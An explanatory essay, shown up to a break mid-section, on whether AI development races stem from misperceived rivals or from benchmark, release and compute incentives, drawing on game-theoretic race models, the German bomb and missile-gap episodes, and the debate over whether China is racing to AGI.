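# Whether AI development races stem from misperception or from benchmark and release incentives

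## Two explanations of an AI race and how to tell them apart

An AI race is a contest in which each developer gives up some safety effort to reach a capability or a market before a rival does. Safety effort is the time, money and staff that go into making a system safe rather than into finishing it sooner or making it more capable. The developer may be a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or a state, in practice mostly the United States or China. Speed or competition alone does not make a race in this sense. Two companies can compete for customers and engineers without cutting their testing, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) counts such companies as cooperating.

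Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use "race" more narrowly, only for actors whose main aim in AI is to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people). They denied that such a race was under way when they wrote, citing modest government investment and the many advanced models that developers release for anyone to run. A company that cuts back its safety tests to launch before a competitor is racing in the wider sense, whether or not it is trying to build AGI.

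One explanation of an AI race is that developers hurry because of misperception, a false belief about a rival's capability, its intentions, or what winning and losing would bring. Another is that they hurry because of a structural incentive, a reward or penalty that would push a developer to hurry even if all its beliefs were true. Better information should slow a race driven by false beliefs, but even perfect information would not stop one driven by incentives.

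In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree along roughly these lines. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger comes from uncertainty, because a state that cannot tell what its rival can do, or means to do, assumes the worst and expands its own programme, and the rival responds in kind. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks it comes from competition itself. He argues that even when nobody misreads a rival, developers cut corners because being first is rewarded and building AI safely is hard. Kreps therefore wants progress to be fast and visible enough for states to follow each other's advances, while Brundage wants strict, verified safety standards.

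### What can be false and what can pay

Political scientists who study war classified misperceptions long before the question arose for AI. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, identifies errors about capabilities and intentions as the most directly relevant to war. Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, uses "misperception" broadly enough to include miscalculated consequences. For an AI company, an error about capabilities might be a belief that a competitor is three months from a model that is really two years away. An error about intentions might be a belief that the competitor will skip its safety tests when it has no such plan. Counting the competitor's chips would help correct the first error but would hardly help with the second.

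Errors about the prize or the danger are a separate kind of misperception because both rivals can share them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people who favour racing overrate the prize. They argue that a winner with only a slight lead may be unable to dominate anyone, and that a rival can close the gap by stealing the leading model.

A hypothetical from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates how much a single belief can matter. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence (a system far beyond human ability in nearly every cognitive task), it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the United States cares above all about its own survival, it builds. If it instead put the chance that China builds one at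 5 per cent, with everything else unchanged, it would abstain.

Uncertainty about a rival can also cause a race, even if neither side holds a false belief. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) call uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities mistrust. They reserve misperception for imperfect observation of the adversary's actions, which is narrower than the usual sense. In their basic model, each side is either normal, and would prefer mutual peace, or bad, and always acts aggressively. If either side puts a high enough probability on facing a bad opponent, both act aggressively, even when both are normal. A developer that gives its rival a 60 per cent chance of being careful may have judged limited evidence well. Such uncertainty still belongs with the belief explanation, since better information would remove it.

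Three structural incentives recur in AI: rank, release timing and compute spending. Rank is a developer's place on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to score AI models) or a leaderboard (a public ranking of models). A high rank benefits the developer to the extent that customers, investors and recruits follow the rankings. Release timing is the gain from launching before a rival, or the loss from launching after it. Brundage reports that outside testers typically got between a few days and a few weeks with a new model in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He acknowledges that better-practised safety teams explain part of the change. Compute spending is money a company has committed to the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Chips lose value and loans fall due while a company waits, so a pause costs it money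 whatever its rivals are doing.

### A game with numbers

Suppose two developers each choose once between caution and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the rival faces the same table.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | T | 2 |

The numbers are an illustration and measure nothing. T stands for what a racer gets against a cautious rival.

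Let p be the probability that the developer puts on its rival's being cautious. Caution then pays 4p on average, since it brings nothing against a racer. Racing pays Tp + 2(1 − p). Caution is the better choice when 4p > Tp + 2(1 − p), which rearranges to

p > 2/(6 − T).

This is a special case of the general condition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. When T = 3, a developer is better off being cautious only if it believes the probability that its rival will be cautious is above 2/3. When T = 3.5, the threshold is 0.8. At T = 4 it reaches 1, so even a developer certain that its rival will be cautious gains nothing from caution. Above 4, no belief about the rival makes caution the better choice.

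Below T = 4, the table describes an assurance game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the other. The classic example is Rousseau's stag hunt, which Jervis applied to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who expects someone to leave should leave too. Above T = 4, the table describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint caution. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Leaving aside choices made at random, the assurance game has two equilibria, one where everyone is cautious and one where everyone races, while the prisoner's dilemma has only the one where everyone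 races.

Incentives determine how much a developer must trust its rival before it will be cautious, and its beliefs determine whether it has that much trust. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.7 probability that its rival will be cautious, and the reward T is 3.5. The developer races. It would stop if it learned something that raised its estimate to 0.85, or if T fell to 3 and its estimate stayed the same. Mistrust and the reward are therefore both correct explanations of this race.

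Payoffs other than T also move the threshold. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives states most strongly. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from 0 to −6, with T back at 3, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.89. Katzke and Futerman stress that restraint needs less trust when a mutual race is much worse than mutual restraint. Cutting the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. They hold that a race to superintelligence would be an assurance game, because it would risk war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home, and that inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect. Much depends on whether those dangers also fall on a state that races alone. If that state's payoff stays above that of joint restraint, making the mutual race worse does not help, as long as restraining alone is still worse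 than a mutual race.

The same difficulty appears in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a developer gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a mutual race, and 0 for restraint against a racer. They then lower the mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because of their doubts about the prize. They write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing alone now ties with joint restraint, and racing still beats restraint by 1 to 0 when the rival races, so a developer with any doubt that its rival will show restraint should race. They ask readers to attend only to the ordering of their numbers, but the tie is part of that ordering. The further benefits they expect from international cooperation would have to make joint restraint worth more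 than racing alone.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one of which may be ahead, that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. In the region of the model they call Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. This happens most readily when the two states are about equally advanced. In the region they call Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough, the states are no longer in Preemption. In another region, the leader pauses while the laggard races, an outcome that the symmetrical table above cannot produce when both players hold the same beliefs.

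Cooperation is also harder when the game is played only once. Jervis notes that when players keep meeting indefinitely, a prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt. AI companies release one model after another, which gives them chances to build trust and to retaliate. But *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* warns that very rapid progress would make the game more like a single round and weaken the reasons to cooperate.

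### The security dilemma

Trust between states is also scarce because of what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive step looks like a threat to another, and often is one. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. A state that knows its own motives are defensive tends to assume that others know this too, so it takes their alarm as a sign of hostility. When they arm in response, it arms further, and both sides may end up less safe than before.

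Misperception explains only half of this. Each side misreads the other's motives, but the loss of safety is real and would remain even if they read each other correctly. Not every rivalry fits this pattern either. Before the Second World War, British leaders were too trusting because they mistakenly believed Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, Gavin recalls being surprised to realise that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War.

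### Two tests

The game suggests two ways to find out what drives a particular race. One is to correct the developers' beliefs while holding their rewards fixed. If they slow down, their beliefs were driving the haste. The other is to change the rewards while holding the beliefs fixed. If they slow down in this case, the rewards were driving it. A developer near its threshold, like the one at 0.7, would respond to either change.

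Inspection is close to a pure belief test because, as Katzke and Futerman point out, verification doesn't change the payoffs. Each side would still race if the other did, but it can now see that the other is not racing. Liability law is closer to a pure change of reward, because a company that must pay for the damage its system does gains less by skimping on safety, whatever it thinks of its competitors.

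Actual cases are messier, partly because the payoffs in the table are those a developer expects. If an inflated idea of the prize has pushed T from 3 to 5, the table looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but the cause is a false belief, and correcting it would restore the assurance game. The rewards to hold fixed are therefore the real ones. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* also observes that trust and incentives move together. A law that lowers T for both companies gives each a reason to expect more caution from the other, so p rises as well. A slowdown after such a law would show that rewards mattered, but not how much of the effect came from changes in beliefs.

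Correct information can also make a race worse. If a developer has been too trusting and learns that its rival really is racing, p falls and the developer will speed up.

It also matters when an observer looks for misperception. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing to AGI may be a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a state races because it wrongly expects its rival to race, the rival may conclude that it has to race too, which makes the expectation true. An observer who looked only after that point would see two well-informed states responding sensibly to each other and miss the mistake that started the race.

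## How knowing a rival's progress changes the risks developers take

Knowing a rival's progress may lead developers to take more risks. In the simple AI race modelled in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Later work has considerably narrowed the conditions under which this result holds.

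### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

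In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. Enmity, e, measures how much worse it is to lose to a rival than to win, and at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at an enmity of 0.4 a team regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmities above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed.

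The maximum capability, μ, determines how far a team can make up for lower capability by taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, this seldom changes who wins, but if they range only up to 0.1, the less careful team nearly always wins. Danger therefore falls as μ rises, whatever the teams know.

### How careful a leader can afford to be

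Suppose there are two teams and both know both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. If the laggard accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s on average, which is the value of a rival's success multiplied by the chance that the leader's AI works. To win, the laggard has to make up the gap by being less careful, so it needs a safety level just below s − Δ. Since a working AI is worth 1 to the winner, s − Δ is also roughly what it would get on average. Overtaking pays when

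s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake. It would lose the race if it went higher and add danger for no benefit if it stayed lower, so it chooses Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and cap. The formula also holds for more than two teams if Δ is the lead over the second-place team.

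With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If it chose 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3. The laggard cannot overtake a leader at 0.2 even by dropping every precaution. A leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions if there is any enmity between them.

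Lower enmity lets the same leader be more careful. At an enmity of 0.4, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.6 allows complete safety. Bova and colleagues use this to examine a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away a share of any enormous profits. If every company pledges half the prize and values the donations as highly as its own profits, the effective enmity halves. For a leader 0.2 ahead with an original enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 per cent, without any change in beliefs about anyone's capability.

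### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and his co-authors compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows even that. They thought the last case was close to AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

If a team that knows nothing about capabilities lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times s. But with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, it would have won anyway and has only added risk. The two effects balance at s = μ/(ne), again capped at 1. When there are two teams and each knows only its own capability x, the formula is s = x/(1 + e), so stronger teams are more careful.

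The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated with the paper's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Case | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

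In the top row, two ignorant teams both choose complete safety, because cutting corners would change the winner only if they were close, and neither can tell whether they are. When they can see each other's capabilities, the leader is more than 1 ahead in a quarter of races and stays completely safe. In the other three-quarters, it is less than 1 ahead and gives up some safety to stay in front. Because the ignorant teams were already completely safe, the information can only reduce safety here.

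Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. A reckless team therefore wins only if its rivals are also weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities (μ) widens. When teams know every team's capability, danger requires only that the top two be close, which is less rare. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 therefore cuts the risk to a quarter of its previous level when teams know only their own capability, but to a little over half when they know every team's.

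Even in this model, information does not always increase the danger. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower and recklessness matters more, two teams are safer when each knows both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. With five teams, ignorance is still slightly safer.

No team in the table holds a false belief, since even the uninformed teams know the true range of capabilities. The right-hand column gives the figures for teams with no uncertainty about capability, so in this model incentives alone can make such teams race.

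### When a small lead does not settle the race

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption. Their two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and luck also helps decide which of them succeeds. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performance, again capability minus safety, the first state wins with probability

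exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The race's decisiveness, m, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each developer has a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 73 per cent at m = 5 and 88 per cent at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

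Disclosure leads rivals to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they discover that they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. If one of two evenly matched rivals lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 73 per cent at m = 10, but only to 55 per cent at m = 2, which may not be worth the extra danger. Close rivals that know each other's capability therefore become much more careful as decisiveness falls. When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states, whose choices respond less to a change in m.

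Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge became more dangerous at a decisiveness of m = 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. This threshold depends on those settings, and above it public knowledge may be only slightly more dangerous. For the same μ and enmity, the formulas of the 2013 model, which describe an infinitely decisive race, give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether knowledge is private or public.

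In this model, total ignorance remains at least as safe as private knowledge, but governments and companies can hardly choose it. Emery-Xu et al. treat it as a limiting case because states usually have some idea of how to build what they are trying to build. The practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and for that choice the 2013 result holds only in some races.

Nobody has a direct measure of decisiveness for AI or any other technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest judging it by how certain people sound about what remains to be done. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It then spent far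 more on the project, and less on safety relative to performance. The United States had also entered the war by then, which must have raised enmity, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the change came from decisiveness.

They also contrast two Cold War programmes in which the rivals were close. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority. The public launch of Sputnik changed that. An American satellite test failed in December, and a launch succeeded early the next year. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had six by 1990, without provoking its rivals into a race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the two programmes differed in many ways besides secrecy.

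### Danger from the losers' systems

In the original model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. But a developer that eventually loses may also test or deploy dangerous systems during the race. The failed American satellite test is an example from another technology. Emery-Xu and his co-authors therefore model overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's weight, γ, ranges from 1, as in the original model, to 0.5, where the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's.

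The lower γ is, the less careful both states become. A state that gives up speed for safety still reduces its chance of winning by just as much, but it now controls only part of the danger. Economists call this a public-good problem, because each state would like the other to provide the protection that both enjoy. When neither state knows any capabilities, spreading the danger multiplies the safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless the state was already at the cap. With enmity at 0.9 and γ at 0.5, the multiplier is 0.55, so a state that would have chosen a safety level of 0.8 chooses 0.44, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

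Simulations in which capabilities are public support the same conclusion. High decisiveness increases the danger and can make a race extremely dangerous even when enmity is fairly low. This is relevant to AI when competing companies all release their own models, because a company can then be harmed by a system that did not win the race. Knowing more about its competitors' capabilities does not give the company control over their precautions.

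### Overestimated rivals and unaware laggards

None of these calculations involves a developer that is mistaken about its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by Eoghan Stafford and co-authors with finding that a developer that overestimates its rival can invest too much in capability and take more risk than it would if it knew the truth. But they also say that both sides in that paper's model know each other's capabilities. Neither side could then overestimate the other, so it is unclear where the finding comes from.

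The claim is nevertheless easy to reproduce with the formula Δ/e. Suppose enmity is 1 and a leader is 0.6 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead. Because of this false belief, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6, which doubles the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 per cent. Correcting the belief would halve the risk.

In the opposite case, the leader is 0.2 ahead but believes it is 0.6 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. A laggard that knows the true gap and the leader's plan can win with a safety level just under 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster a little over 60 per cent. If the leader learns the true gap, it cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. This comparison assumes a well-informed laggard. A laggard that shared the leader's mistake would expect to lose, and at an enmity of 1 it would have no reason to take precautions.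 It might then win by accident with a system that was certain to cause a disaster.

A laggard that knows the true gap may still take dangerous risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study states that can deploy a technology before learning to limit its risks. A laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is not so far behind cuts corners on safety and gambles on the technology. In that case the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, fully informed rivals are most dangerous when they are level.

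A developer that is behind may also not know it. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, 2019) models two competitors that must complete an early stage and then a final stage to win a prize. Suppose that full effort costs 1 a year and takes, on average, half a year to complete the early stage and a year to complete the final stage. Suppose also that both stages are known to be achievable and that money next year is worth as much as money now. A competitor that has completed the early stage will continue for any prize above 1. A competitor still in the early stage needs a prize of at least 2 to continue once it learns that its rival has reached the final stage.

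With a prize of 1.8, a developer that is behind quits as soon as it learns of its rival's progress. Without that news, it keeps working for about eleven months, until it is three-quarters sure that its rival is ahead. With a prize of 2 or more, the news does not make it quit. A developer that thinks AGI is worth almost any cost would therefore keep going even after learning that it was behind.

Bimpikis and colleagues were advising sponsors who want an invention, so they count a laggard's departure as a loss. The competitors in their model choose how hard to work but not how safely, and accidents can't happen. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager draw the lesson for safety that a developer may stop pursuing the prize when it learns it is far behind, which reduces the danger. But news of progress also has what Bimpikis and colleagues call an encouragement effect. When nobody is sure that the goal can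 be reached, one competitor's success in the early stage shows the others that it can, which gives them a reason to work harder.

### Which beliefs to correct

A developer that is comfortably ahead but thinks its rival is close behind gives up safety to protect a lead that is not in danger, so it should be told the truth. A laggard that is hopelessly behind may also benefit from the truth, if it is not too hostile and does not value the prize too highly. The news could come with an offer of a pact. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses one in which the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap between the two.

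Beliefs about enmity are safer to correct than beliefs about capability. In both information models, lower enmity reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. A developer that exaggerates what a rival would do with a victory, or how much the winner would gain, overestimates enmity (e). Correcting this should make the developer more careful even when the rival is close. Some enmity may be justified, and information will not remove that part.

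Correcting exaggerated beliefs about how decisive a race will be could make it safer, since more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A company that expects a lead of a few weeks to settle the contest will give up more safety for that lead than one that expects its competitors to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could add to the danger in this way. They also suggest, without modelling it, that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive.

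Developers may also underestimate how bad a disaster would be. Emery-Xu and two coauthors find that safety rises, or at least does not fall, as the average damage from a disaster increases. They use this finding to compare democracies with autocracies, but a developer that came to expect more damage should likewise be at least as careful as before. News that a technology has become safer is less reliably helpful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that when rivals are holding back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt them to deploy, which may cancel the benefit or even increase the danger.

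Correcting developers' beliefs about their rivals is most likely to backfire when it reveals a close and decisive race. If two developers each believed they were far ahead, learning that they were level would give both a reason to cut testing. A leader that had underestimated its rival would hurry, much as the United States did after Sputnik. A hostile laggard that had thought its position hopeless might start taking big risks if it learned that the gap was small. If the disclosure also showed for the first time that some capability was achievable, developers that had not been pursuing it could join the race.

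These warnings apply to rivals that choose separately and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that where agreements are possible, states can use information to make their own restraint conditional on the other side's. Two developers may need disclosure to agree to slow down, even if the same disclosure would make them hurry when each acts alone.

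## Wrong beliefs about a rival state, from the German bomb to China's AI plans

Twice between 1939 and 1961, the United States rushed to build a new weapon because it believed a hostile power was rushing to build the same one. Both times, the hostile power had decided not to. American officials eventually learned the truth in each case, so we can see what effect learning it had.

### The German bomb

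The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and the physicists who had fled to America knew of no reason Germany would lose that lead. In August 1939 two of them, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt urging him to act. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

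Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay based mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, the armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. It would also have used materials and workers needed for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, could not rule out that a chain reaction would ignite the atmosphere. The Americans wrongly thought that Hitler had committed the resources to build a bomb, though they were right about his hostility and his physicists' ability.

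The Allies got good evidence that Germany had no bomb in late 1944, when an intelligence team following the armies through Europe read German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left that winter because Germany had no bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Ellsberg writes that fear of a German monopoly drove the scientists until the day Germany surrendered, so the news had either not reached most of them or not persuaded them. In July 1945 Szilard and some 70 others petitioned the government to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. The government had another use for the bomb in the war with Japan, and it had already spent most of the money.

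### The missile gap

Belief in a "missile gap" began with real Soviet successes. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, after an American missile test had failed in June, and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind.

Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. He recalls that by summer 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, or by 1959 with a crash effort, and thousands later in the 1960s. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States little to retaliate with.

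According to Ellsberg's account of a new intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles in 1961, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still far fewer than several hundred. The Soviet Union had decided in 1958 not to build a large force of its early missiles. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hid this by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

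The new figure also changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet intentions. The years from 1959 to 1962 had been the Soviet Union's only chance to build a force that could disarm the United States, and it had not tried. He concluded that it was probably not pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. The number of missiles a rival has built can therefore be evidence of its aims, at least when it could have built many more.

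In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, signalled in a public speech that the United States knew there was no gap. He spoke during a Soviet party congress, four days after Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and Soviet leaders took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. *Are you really in a race?* treats the Soviet Union's test of the largest bomb ever exploded, nine days later, as part of the response, but this is doubtful because Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke. Still, the speech did little to calm the rivalry, and the Cuban missile crisis followed a year later.

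American missile numbers kept rising after the correction and passed 1,000 later in the decade. By then the Soviet Union was building up its own force, so some of the growth may have been a response to a threat that had become real.

### Why the corrections changed so little

Neither programme slowed when the mistaken belief was corrected, but both corrections came late. The Allies took more than two years to learn of Germany's decision, and the United States took about three to learn of the Soviet one. By then the laboratories and factories existed, and many people had a stake in them. Szilard and Ellsberg changed their minds about what they had helped to start, but neither could stop it.

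Correcting these beliefs earlier might have had more effect. The essay suggests that the atomic bomb might have arrived a decade later without the fear of Hitler, and that the ICBM build-up might have come about five years later without the belief in a missile gap. These are guesses, and the world war and the launch of Sputnik could each have been reason enough for a large American programme even without those fears.

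Leaders may also disbelieve accurate information because it comes from an adversary. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and his government destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders still assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they violated the treaty themselves and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

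States can also underestimate their rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one four years after Hiroshima, with much help from spies. The cases in *Are you really in a race?* show that capable people with access to secret intelligence can be badly wrong for years. Because the paper set out to collect mistaken races, it cannot establish how often fears of a rival turn out to be wrong.

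### The case that China is not racing to AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* pointed out, on the day the commission's 793-page report was published, that the report gives no evidence for this. The report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the US race to build it.

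Helberg's sentence could mean that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first, or that Chinese companies are. Most of the evidence against his claim concerns the government.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has made the fullest case that the claim of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is false. His 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, describes this story as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this with approval and adds that neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race are yet present. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper that supplied much of the material for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI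 race*, a 2026 article in the magazine Transformer.

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, and Transformer notes that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It is meant to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to support the economy and cope with demographic problems. At a press conference in December 2026, the industry ministry reported progress in the same terms, saying that more than 30 per cent of large industrial firms now use AI in production (24 Chasa, *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*). VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes Chinese officials as intent on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

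When Transformer published its article, the Chinese government had also not made a concerted move to centralise compute, which is necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI, according to the magazine. Investment in Chinese AI is smaller too. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

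Many Chinese researchers also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers were unconvinced that AGI was imminent.

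Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The American government has not centralised compute either, because companies rather than the state are trying to build AGI there. The lack of a state project is therefore weak evidence that China is not racing. The investment figures compare one start-up with the best-known American developer. Chinese laboratories may also spend less because they lack the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Germany gave up its bomb partly because it lacked materials and workers, which is not evidence of restraint on Hitler's part.

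The sources also overlap, since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote the book chapter, the unpublished paper and the article with Loke. But others have reached similar conclusions independently. Steve Hsu, whom the essayist Gwern Branwen describes as a long-time China hawk, spoke to investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. According to Gwern's summary, which Obsolete reprints, Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project, but a quiet confidence that China could let the Americans go first, catch up within a few years and make the money. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West, so he might have been expected to report something different.

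### The case that it is

The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Some now discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improvement as a plain idea. He has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

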